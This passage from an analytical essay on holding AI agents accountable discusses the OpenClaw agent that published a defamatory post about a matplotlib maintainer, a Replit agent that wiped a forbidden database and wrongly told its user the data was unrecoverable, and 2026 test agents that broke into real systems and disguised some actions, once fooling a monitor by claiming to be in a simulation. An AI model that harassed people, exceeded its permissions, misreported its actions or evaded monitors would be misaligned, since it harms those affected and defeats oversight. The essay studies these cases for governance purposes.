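Nguyen and colleagues tested their 20 questions on OpenClaw, the free software that ran the crabby-rathbun agent. OpenClaw connects language models to a computer and lets them act online with little supervision. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, "a scientific coding specialist", and had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X.

Matplotlib's maintainers required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. After he closed the agent's proposal, it researched his past work and personal information. It then published a post that called him insecure and prejudiced, accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts.

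In his first post about the attack, Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wrote that this person was responsible for the agent in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. OpenClaw requires no registration, and no company could shut the agent down, because people run their own copies of the software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

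In his second post, Shambaugh says that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. He also describes how the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. When he pointed this out, Ars Technica took the article down and admitted what had happened. AI systems had produced two sets of falsehoods about him within a few days. He got a retraction from Ars Technica, a publisher he could name, but the agent's attack stayed online even after the agent had apologised for it.

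The operator came forward six days after the attack but never gave a name, so Nguyen and colleagues are in a sense right that the operator was unidentifiable for over a week. In a statement reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the operator called the project "a social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional".

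The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down if it was right. Both the operator and the agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines were added. This makes the operator's responsibility harder to judge, though they had chosen software that let an agent rewrite its own instructions and then barely supervised the agent.

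The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applied only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The operator then deleted the machines the agent had run on. This made the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable", according to its GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The evidence that might have settled how far the operator directed the attack is probably gone. Someone legally required to answer for the agent would have had a reason to keep it.

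Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, but no sign that people had deferred to the agent's judgement, claimed that it was too complex to govern, or neglected accountability for profit. They were most struck by a reversal of the usual worry about treating AI as human, which is that users will blame the machine instead of the known people behind it. In this case, the agent was the only party anyone could see, and it had a human-sounding name.

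The figure of 17 is less impressive than it sounds, partly because it combines answers about the OpenClaw software with answers about this one agent. For example, the researchers count nominal responsibility as present because OpenClaw has no central off switch, but the operator could switch this agent off and eventually did. They count a lack of legal personhood as present because nobody took legal action, but the operator was almost certainly a human whom Shambaugh could have sued if he had known who it was. They also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system. Most of the 17 conditions would have mattered much less if the operator had not been anonymous.

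### Assigning someone to answer by rule

The law often decides who must answer without working out who was in control. A professional whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog and said that if a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner. Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, including ones they never ordered. A legislature could similarly make deployers answer for their AI agents, which would deal with both the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap.

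A Canadian tribunal reached much the same result under existing law. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812. The tribunal did not need to establish why the chatbot made the mistake.

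This is a serious objection to the claim that accountability can be unachievable, and Nguyen and colleagues concede much of it. They place their conditions on a scale. Companies could deal with some of them using existing measures, such as a clear division of duties, but most would require new rules or incentives. Accountability is conceptually unachievable only at the far end, because no candidate there has the necessary capacities, and even then they accept that a law can move liability to humans. So their claim that no effort will help holds only while the arrangement stays as it is, and a rule that makes the deployer answer changes it.

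Making a human liable does not always produce an account of the decision, however. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that employers are legally responsible for discriminatory hiring even when they cannot inspect the software that ranked the applicants. A court can make such an employer pay, and can ask why it chose this supplier and what tests it ran. But the employer cannot explain the ranking, and the supplier, which perhaps could, may have no duty to do so. Unless such a rule gives the deployer a right to information from its suppliers, it makes the deployer a moral crumple zone, liable for decisions it cannot explain.

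Medsker and Virmani add that Moffatt's case was unusually simple. He had suffered a definite loss, one company had obviously caused it, and a tribunal could hear his complaint. Shambaugh did not even have a company to complain about. A rule that deployers must answer for their agents would have confirmed what he already believed, but it would not have helped him find the operator.

### Binding each agent to a person

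One remedy is to link every agent to a person or organisation that a court can summon. Companies that sell identity systems to businesses already register agents and link them to verified sponsors. An identifier can make an agent visible without revealing who runs it, so the remedy requires a reliable way to trace an action to the agent and the agent to the person or organisation responsible.

He and colleagues describe a system of this kind for China that some of their own institutions helped build. They compare four approaches to accountability. They argue that monitoring agents, giving them public reputations and restricting what they can do are all useful, but only attribution to a legal person gives an injured party someone to sue. The system is designed to provide that attribution while letting operators withhold their names from the websites and companies their agents deal with.

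1. The operator proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face.
2. The service sends the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but no name.
3. The Center records a digital key for each agent the operator links, and issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind it.
4. When the agent uses a website or other service that demands proof, it presents evidence of the credential, and the service keeps a record.
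5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match the number to a name.

Neither body can identify an operator on its own, but both belong to the same state, and no technical barrier prevents an authority with power over them from improperly combining their records. The system does not notify the operator when this happens. He and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and accept that a scheme requiring several parties to unlock an identity cryptographically would better resist abuse. Their paper appeared before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and reports no results from actual use.

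Binding also leaves problems for the people whom agents harm. An operator can pay or pressure somebody else to register, so that a trace leads to a real person who did not run the agent and may have no money. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened under other real-name systems. Sub-agents can share their parent agent's key, so a trace may identify the group without showing which of them acted. This matters little if one operator answers for all of them, but it makes the operator's explanation harder to check.

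Victims cannot start a trace themselves. If GitHub had required this kind of credential, Shambaugh would still have needed to persuade a legal authority to act over a blog post, and that authority might have been unable to reach an operator in another country. The system is also voluntary, so although services can refuse agents without a credential, many will accept them anyway. Some harm also happens outside any service that checks.

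He and colleagues write that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it, because people knowingly accept accountability when they link one. This would be a perverse legal rule, since the crabby-rathbun operator could have escaped responsibility by not registering. It would make more sense for the law to hold operators responsible whether or not they register, and to use registration to find them.

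### Whether an agent can answer for itself

Some researchers want AI agents to take part in accountability directly. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts to others and demand accounts from them. The agent would have to keep suitable records while it worked, choose which to present, answer follow-up questions, and change its behaviour after a judgement.

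They illustrate this with a hypothetical earthquake. A robot carrying supplies makes way for another that is rescuing casualties, then meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the robot why it took that route and why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow a survey for urgent missions only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator reduces the minimum age to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the missing supplies.

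The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone maintenance. A few days later, several stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates, finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and requires that one be consulted in future. In this story, the robots give useful accounts of what they did, but a human has to answer for the rules they followed and for the decision to delay maintenance.

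This division of labour is plausible. An agent that can answer questions about its records would save a regulator from reading thousands of log entries, and correcting a faulty rule is a real consequence that prevents further harm. But Cranefield and Oren have not built such a system, and they list many unsolved problems, including how an agent should decide what to leave out of its account.

An agent's answers can also be false. In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a company database while its instructions forbade any changes. According to Medsker and Virmani, it told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he did. A regulator questioning an agent would therefore need independent logs to check its answers.

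The AI agent MJ Rathbun gave an account of sorts when it apologised to Shambaugh, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it immediately continued submitting code to other projects. The apology bound nobody, because the agent had no duty to make it and the operator had not agreed to its contents.

A few legal scholars have proposed treating AI systems as legal persons, as the law already does with companies. A court could then order an agent to pay compensation from its own funds or insurance. This might help people whose injuries can't be traced to a human. But operators who had to provide the funds would have an incentive to provide as little as possible. Even without such a law, Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as a separate entity. If it had succeeded, Moffatt could have claimed his C$812 only from the chatbot, which had no money.

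## Who has the right to question and judge

Moffatt got his C$812 because a Canadian tribunal had the right to hear his complaint, reject Air Canada's answer and order it to pay. Others, such as reporters and worried passengers, could have questioned Air Canada about its chatbot, but the airline could have ignored them.

### Five kinds of forum

Bovens sorts the forums that public organisations face into political, legal, administrative, professional and social types. The same types can help identify who might question the companies that build and run AI agents.

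| Type | Who could fill the role for AI agents | What they can demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliaments, ministers and, informally, the press | Testimony and public answers | They may have no power over a private or foreign company |
| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Evidence and a defence | Someone has to bring a case |
| Administrative | Regulators, ombudsmen, audit offices and outside auditors | Documents, logs and sometimes access to the model | Their mandate and staff may be too small |
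| Professional | Disciplinary bodies, such as those for doctors | An account of how a member used the agent | Most software developers don't answer to one |
| Social | Customers, affected persons and campaign groups | Usually only what the company agrees to tell them | They cannot compel a reply |

Political accountability follows the chain of delegation in reverse. Civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. If the housing agency's AI agent wrongly refused hundreds of claims, a parliamentary committee could question the minister about it. A private company is not part of this chain. In 2026 Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the cybersecurity risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation reportedly came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants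 European Commission access to new model*.

Courts have much more power over companies, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed legal standards. But a court normally decides only the dispute in front of it. If the passenger whose seat the booking agent cancelled sued the travel company, the judge might award her the cost of a new ticket without considering whether the agent should have been able to cancel other people's bookings.

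A regulator can take on that wider question, and so can an audit office if a public body runs the agent. Bovens notes that several national audit offices now examine whether public spending is efficient and effective as well as lawful. An audit office could therefore check both whether the agency followed the rules when it bought the software and how often the housing agent refuses valid claims.

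A doctor who let an agent choose prescriptions might have to justify this to a professional disciplinary tribunal, which would judge the decision by the standards of medicine. Most people who build agents face no real equivalent. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics, but nobody has to join it to write software.

Customers and affected persons are both social forums, but a customer has a contract and can take their business elsewhere. The passenger has no contract with the travel company that cancelled her seat, so the company loses nothing if she is angry. Campaign groups can sometimes get an answer on behalf of people like her. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing a model without the safeguards that its own safety framework called for. Fortune (2026) reported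 that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but accepted that its wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project had no authority to decide whose reading was correct.

Weak forums can still have some effect. Dutch school inspectors publish their reports online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents act on them, yet headteachers increasingly feel obliged to explain themselves in public. Headteachers also have to deal with the inspectors, so it is hard to know how much they would explain if they answered only to parents. The press can create similar pressure. On the day OpenAI published a technical report on one of its agents' attacks, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported what the company had still not disclosed.

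A deployer's own managers are also a forum, because employees must answer to them. Managers can read the logs, question the staff and change an agent's permissions the same day, which no outside body can do. But they also have to answer for the result, so a manager who approved the booking agent's permissions has an obvious reason not to look closely at how the agent used them.

### What a forum needs in order to work

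A body with the right title still needs six things to hold anyone to account, and several of them are hard to get if only the company that runs an agent has its logs.

| Condition | In the travel case | If only the company has the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The law lets the regulator investigate the cancellation | The regulator keeps its mandate but may never have a reason to use it |
| Access | It can obtain the log and settings and interview staff | It sees what the company selects |
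| Expertise | Its staff can understand how the agent works | They cannot check the company's interpretation |
| Time | It can finish before the company replaces the agent or deletes the log | The company decides how quickly material arrives |
| Independence | The company cannot choose the investigators or edit their findings | Investigators may soften their criticism to be let in again |
| Knowledge that there is something to ask about | The passenger complains | Nobody outside learns of harm that its victims have not noticed |

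The last condition is easy to overlook because examples of accountability usually begin with a complaint. The passenger will discover at the airport that she has no seat. But if a recruitment agent discards someone's application by mistake, the applicant will probably assume that a better candidate got the job. Even a regulator with excellent lawyers and unlimited access would not help this applicant unless someone had a reason to review the decision.

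### The test agents that entered real systems

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a similar case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were doing cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be closed off from the internet.

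The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered outside systems | 11–13 July | From April |
| The company recognised what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
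| It began telling the affected organisations | 20 July | 27 July |
| It told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Anthropic had records of its incidents for up to three months before anyone recognised them. It started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three incidents within two days. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Hugging Face was in a slightly better position because it had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not tell it about the agents until four days later.

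The affected organisations could hardly have asked for an account before the companies informed them. Hugging Face knew that it had been harmed but not whom to question, and the organisations Anthropic reached did not know about the harm. After that, they could ask for more information and could presumably go to court, but the companies and their contractors held the detailed records of the agents' behaviour.

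OpenAI's managers should have been much better placed to ask questions. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. The employees on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline and made some repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet realise that agents were communicating with each other or why this mattered. The company had the logs, the alarms and the authority to stop the tests, but the people with that authority did not know what questions to ask.

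A government body found a separate incident without waiting for a company to report it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The case differs from the others because the institute was running the test itself and had deliberately given the model internet access. But it suggests that an outside body is much more likely to find trouble if it runs some of its own tests.

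### What the European Commission had done by December 2026

The European Commission heard about the incidents before the public did. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission privately. A Commission official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission was receiving information, but it could not then use the AI Act to make the companies answer further questions.

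That changed two days later, on 2 August, when the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission obtains access to models, appoints independent experts and opens proceedings. Companies can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. These procedures closely match Bovens's idea of a forum.

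The Commission began by sending written questions about safety, security and model training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. In September, the Commission also received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Until the office rejected the voluntary documents, the companies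 had decided what counted as enough. The rejection is the clearest sign so far that the Commission is acting as a forum.

By 6 December, more than four months after the disclosures, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not passed judgement or opened formal proceedings. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that it was preparing to investigate both companies, perhaps that month or in January, and that fines were possible. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

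Part of the reason may be that the AI Act might not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The exclusion seems to fit the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it never intended to release.

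People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the Act applied only after release, the word "development" would have little purpose.

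Article 2 also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but this is a weaker argument for applying the Act to the break-ins. Although the agents reached the real world, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the break-ins. The argument from Article 55 is more convincing, but mainly for models that a company sells. A company could argue that it never became the provider of a model it kept to itself. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will have no mandate over some of the most capable models while companies test them without their usual safeguards.

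The Commission also has limited expertise and time. Pisonero Hernández counted only 40 people working on AI safety there in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, barely more than the number of companies that received the requests. A panel of independent experts, most of them academics, helps the Commission. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

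The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. Stieffatre explains in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* that the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. These alerts could bring a problem to the Commission's attention without a complaint from a victim, though the experts would still have to learn about the problem somehow.

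### Investigators whom the companies invite

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the OpenAI investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published detailed conclusions about what the agents had done.

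OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore ask how the agents behaved, but not whether the company had responded properly to the alarms in June and July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

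METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings. A forum with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

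A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where METR posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it for the most serious incidents. METR has called for independent experts to lead or review such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

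The investigation still involved real questioning rather than just public relations. When METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data, although it was free to refuse. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms, giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

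The US government wants to make outside scrutiny more regular. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

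The companies will therefore choose their own auditors. This doesn't necessarily make the audits worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who check their finances. But in Britain, for example, financial auditors have a legal right to see a company's books and to get explanations from its staff. They report to the shareholders, who can remove the directors. To be more than consultants, AI auditors would need similar rights and would need to report to people with similar power over the company.

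Who receives an auditor's findings therefore matters more than who pays the auditor. An auditor who reports only to the company's executives helps management supervise its staff, and outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. If the findings also go to a government body that can act on them, the auditor becomes part of a much stronger forum. The auditor's powers also matter. An audit of written policies might have found nothing wrong at OpenAI in June, while an auditor who could read the alarms and interview the staff on call might have asked why the test was still running.

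Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord does not by itself give the government a legal right to insist on any of this. The auditors could still hold the companies to account in Bovens's sense, since he counts obligations that an organisation takes on itself. But a company that dislikes its auditor's questions might hire another auditor unless it had to explain the change to someone.

### When forums want different things

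After a serious incident, a company may have to answer to its customers, the organisations it harmed, several regulators, a parliament and the press at once. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each of them wants different information and judges the company by different criteria, so the same conduct may satisfy one and outrage another.

The political scientist Jonathan Koppell argued in 2005 that conflicting expectations of accountability can defeat it altogether. He studied ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, and found that people who wanted it to be accountable meant different things. Some wanted it to be open about its work or to face consequences for its performance. Others wanted it to obey those with authority over it, follow the rules, or meet the needs of the people it served. An organisation that tries to do all of this may shift from one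 demand to another and satisfy nobody. Koppell called this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

AI companies already face some of these conflicts. The public and the affected organisations wanted to hear about the incidents quickly, but a good account takes time. Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September, after further tests, it withdrew much of this interpretation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. It said that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the earlier analysis.

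Openness can also conflict with the interests of victims. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. Researchers need those transcripts to check its conclusions, but a company whose weak passwords appear in them would not want them published.

The lack of common rules across forums makes accountability harder. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was working with dozens of government agencies around the world, and that the company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour by agents. This is partly an excuse, because OpenAI could have told people more without one. But a company that receives dozens of different questionnaires may well focus on producing consistent paperwork instead of finding out what went wrong. It can also tell each forum that another is already handling the matter.

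Answering to several forums also has advantages. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company found the relevant transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. A company that answered only to the Commission might never have had to collect that material.

Koppell's argument therefore seems strongest where forums give an actor incompatible instructions, such as to publish a transcript and to keep it secret. It is a weaker reason to have fewer forums asking questions. The Commission, a court and METR could all examine the same preserved records and reach different judgements, because the Commission would apply the AI Act, the court the law on compensation, and METR its own view of how models ought to behave. Somebody needs to decide which demand takes priority when a company cannot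 satisfy them all, but nobody has that job for most AI agents.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be a forum

Outside investigators and companies increasingly rely on AI to read the records. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time and spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 years. METR had far fewer transcripts, but they were so long that it had to delegate much of its analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

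AI reviewers can make mistakes that matter for accountability. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true. A human investigator could make the same mistake, but would perhaps be more likely to check the claim against the model's actions. The record may also be false. METR found that OpenAI's agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

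More accurate reviewers would reduce these problems, but it would still be unclear whether an AI reviewer could be a forum. There is a reasonable case that it could. It might ask the booking agent why it cancelled a seat, find the reason inadequate and suspend the agent's access to the airline. The reviewer would have questioned, judged and imposed a consequence within seconds, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired official would.

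This exchange leaves out the travel company, the party that owes the passenger an explanation. Suspending the agent is a way of controlling software. If the company set up the reviewer, its managers can also change the reviewer's instructions or switch it off when its findings are inconvenient. The reviewer is then, however good its questions are, a tool management uses to supervise its own operations.

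A regulator could instead run the reviewer and send the reviewer's questions to the company. The company would have to reply, but only because the law obliges it to answer the regulator. Similarly, a speed camera detects the offence and may even trigger the fine automatically, but it is not the forum, because the driver owes the money to a public authority and can dispute the fine in court.

A legislature could give an AI system the legal authority to judge companies. Bovens's definition doesn't rule this out, because a forum's authority comes from its relationship with the actor, not from being human. But courts and regulators have to give reasons for their judgements, and people can appeal against them. An AI with the same authority would need somebody above it who could examine its reasons and overturn its decisions. A regulator that uses AI to read logs already has this role. If its software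 wrongly cleared the travel company, the passenger would complain to the regulator, and an official there would have to explain why the agency had relied on the software.

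## Consequences for those responsible and redress for those harmed

Suppose the transport regulator decides that the travel company should never have let its agent cancel other people's bookings. It could fine the company, order it to change the agent, make it pay for the passenger's new ticket, or publish its findings. These consequences serve different purposes, and achieving one purpose often does little for the others.

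| Purpose | In the travel case | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: making careless conduct cost more than it saves | The company pays a fine | The fine goes to the state, so the passenger is still out of pocket |
| Correction: stopping the harm from happening again | An employee must confirm every cancellation | The company loses nothing by having waited for a complaint |
| Compensation: making up for the injured person's loss | The company pays for a new ticket | The agent may cancel another seat tomorrow |
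| Learning: helping others avoid the mistake | The regulator publishes how the cancellation happened | Other companies can ignore the findings |

Deterrence depends on the chance of a penalty as well as its size. Suppose the company saves €2 million a year by not having employees confirm cancellations, and would face a €15 million fine if the regulator found out. If the chance of being found out is 5 per cent a year, the expected cost is €750,000, and a company that cares only about money will take the risk. At 20 per cent, the expected cost is €3 million, which is more than the company saves, so it will not take the risk. Reliable logs can raise the chance of detection without any change in the fine.

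### Why correcting the agent is not enough

The quickest response to a harmful agent is to switch it off, retrain it or reduce its permissions. After the Replit agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, the company's chief executive announced several such changes. According to Medsker and Virmani, Replit would automatically separate development work from live data, make an agent's actions easier to undo, and add a planning-only mode. Future customers probably gain more from these measures than from a fine. But Replit could adopt all of them without explaining why it had not done so earlier.

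Retraining also leaves out the people who made the important decisions. The booking agent has no money to lose and did not choose its permissions. If the travel company replaces it with a better model that can still cancel any booking, the managers who approved that access have faced no consequence and may have learned nothing. Deleting an agent can also hinder an investigation, because an investigator may need to run the same version again to find out what went wrong.

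Companies can be fined, made to pay compensation or ordered to withdraw a product, while individuals can be dismissed, demoted, banned from their profession or given criminal penalties. A company's shareholders mostly bear the cost of a fine, and the manager responsible may have moved to another job by the time the company pays it.

### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

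| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a purpose that the Act bans | 7% or €35 million |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | 3% or €15 million |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million |
| Giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules, and also for ignoring a formal request for information, answering it misleadingly or refusing access to a model. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

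The fines are less useful against deployers. The logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so no authority can fine a company for failing to keep a recruitment agent's logs. Each EU country also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so the housing agency that refused the woman's claim might be exempt. Fining the agency would not get her the benefit in any case.

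### How withholding records can lose a case

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took reasonable care. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult when the manufacturer holds the logs, so the directive connects disclosure to the burden of proof:

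1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits of necessity and proportion and with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

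Suppose an AI agent that manages a family's heating turns it off in January, and a frozen pipe bursts and floods the house. The agent ignored a frost warning, and its log recorded this. The family can use the log to prove a defect if the provider hands it over, and the court presumes a defect if the provider withholds it. Without that presumption, the provider might have won because the family could not prove a defect. A provider also has a strong reason to produce a log that would clear it.

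Courts must also presume a defect when a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

These rules would help only some victims of AI agents. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither the passenger who buys a new ticket nor the woman refused a benefit has a claim under it. The directive makes manufacturers and importers liable, but not companies that use a product without substantially modifying it.

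The duty to disclose applies only to evidence that exists. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A provider could therefore delete a log before anyone asked for it. If the deletion broke no other rule, the injured person would have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

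A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission made in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It covered claims that someone's fault had caused harm through AI. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed that those who refused had breached their duty of care. The woman who was denied a benefit might have used this to get the housing agency's records, if national law allowed her claim. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss or discrimination therefore depend on existing law, which differs between countries.

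### What courts have done without new laws

Existing law can be enough when the facts are simple, as they were in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on its website, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so he did not need the airline's records.

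The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline objected that the chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. Moffatt received C$812, of which about C$651 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

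The ruling helped Moffatt but would do little to deter an airline, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning also applies better to chatbots than to agents. The travel company's agent gave the passenger no information before it cancelled her seat, so she could not have relied on a false statement and would need some other legal ground.

Another case may determine whether companies that supply AI systems to employers can be held liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and argues that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40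 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, but they show that suppliers, and not only their customers, may have to defend such claims in court.

### Robodebt and the advice that officials left out

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large the gap can be between compensating those harmed and sanctioning those responsible. It used a fixed rule, not an AI agent, but officials had delegated decisions about people's debts to software, and some had been warned about the rule before the scheme began.

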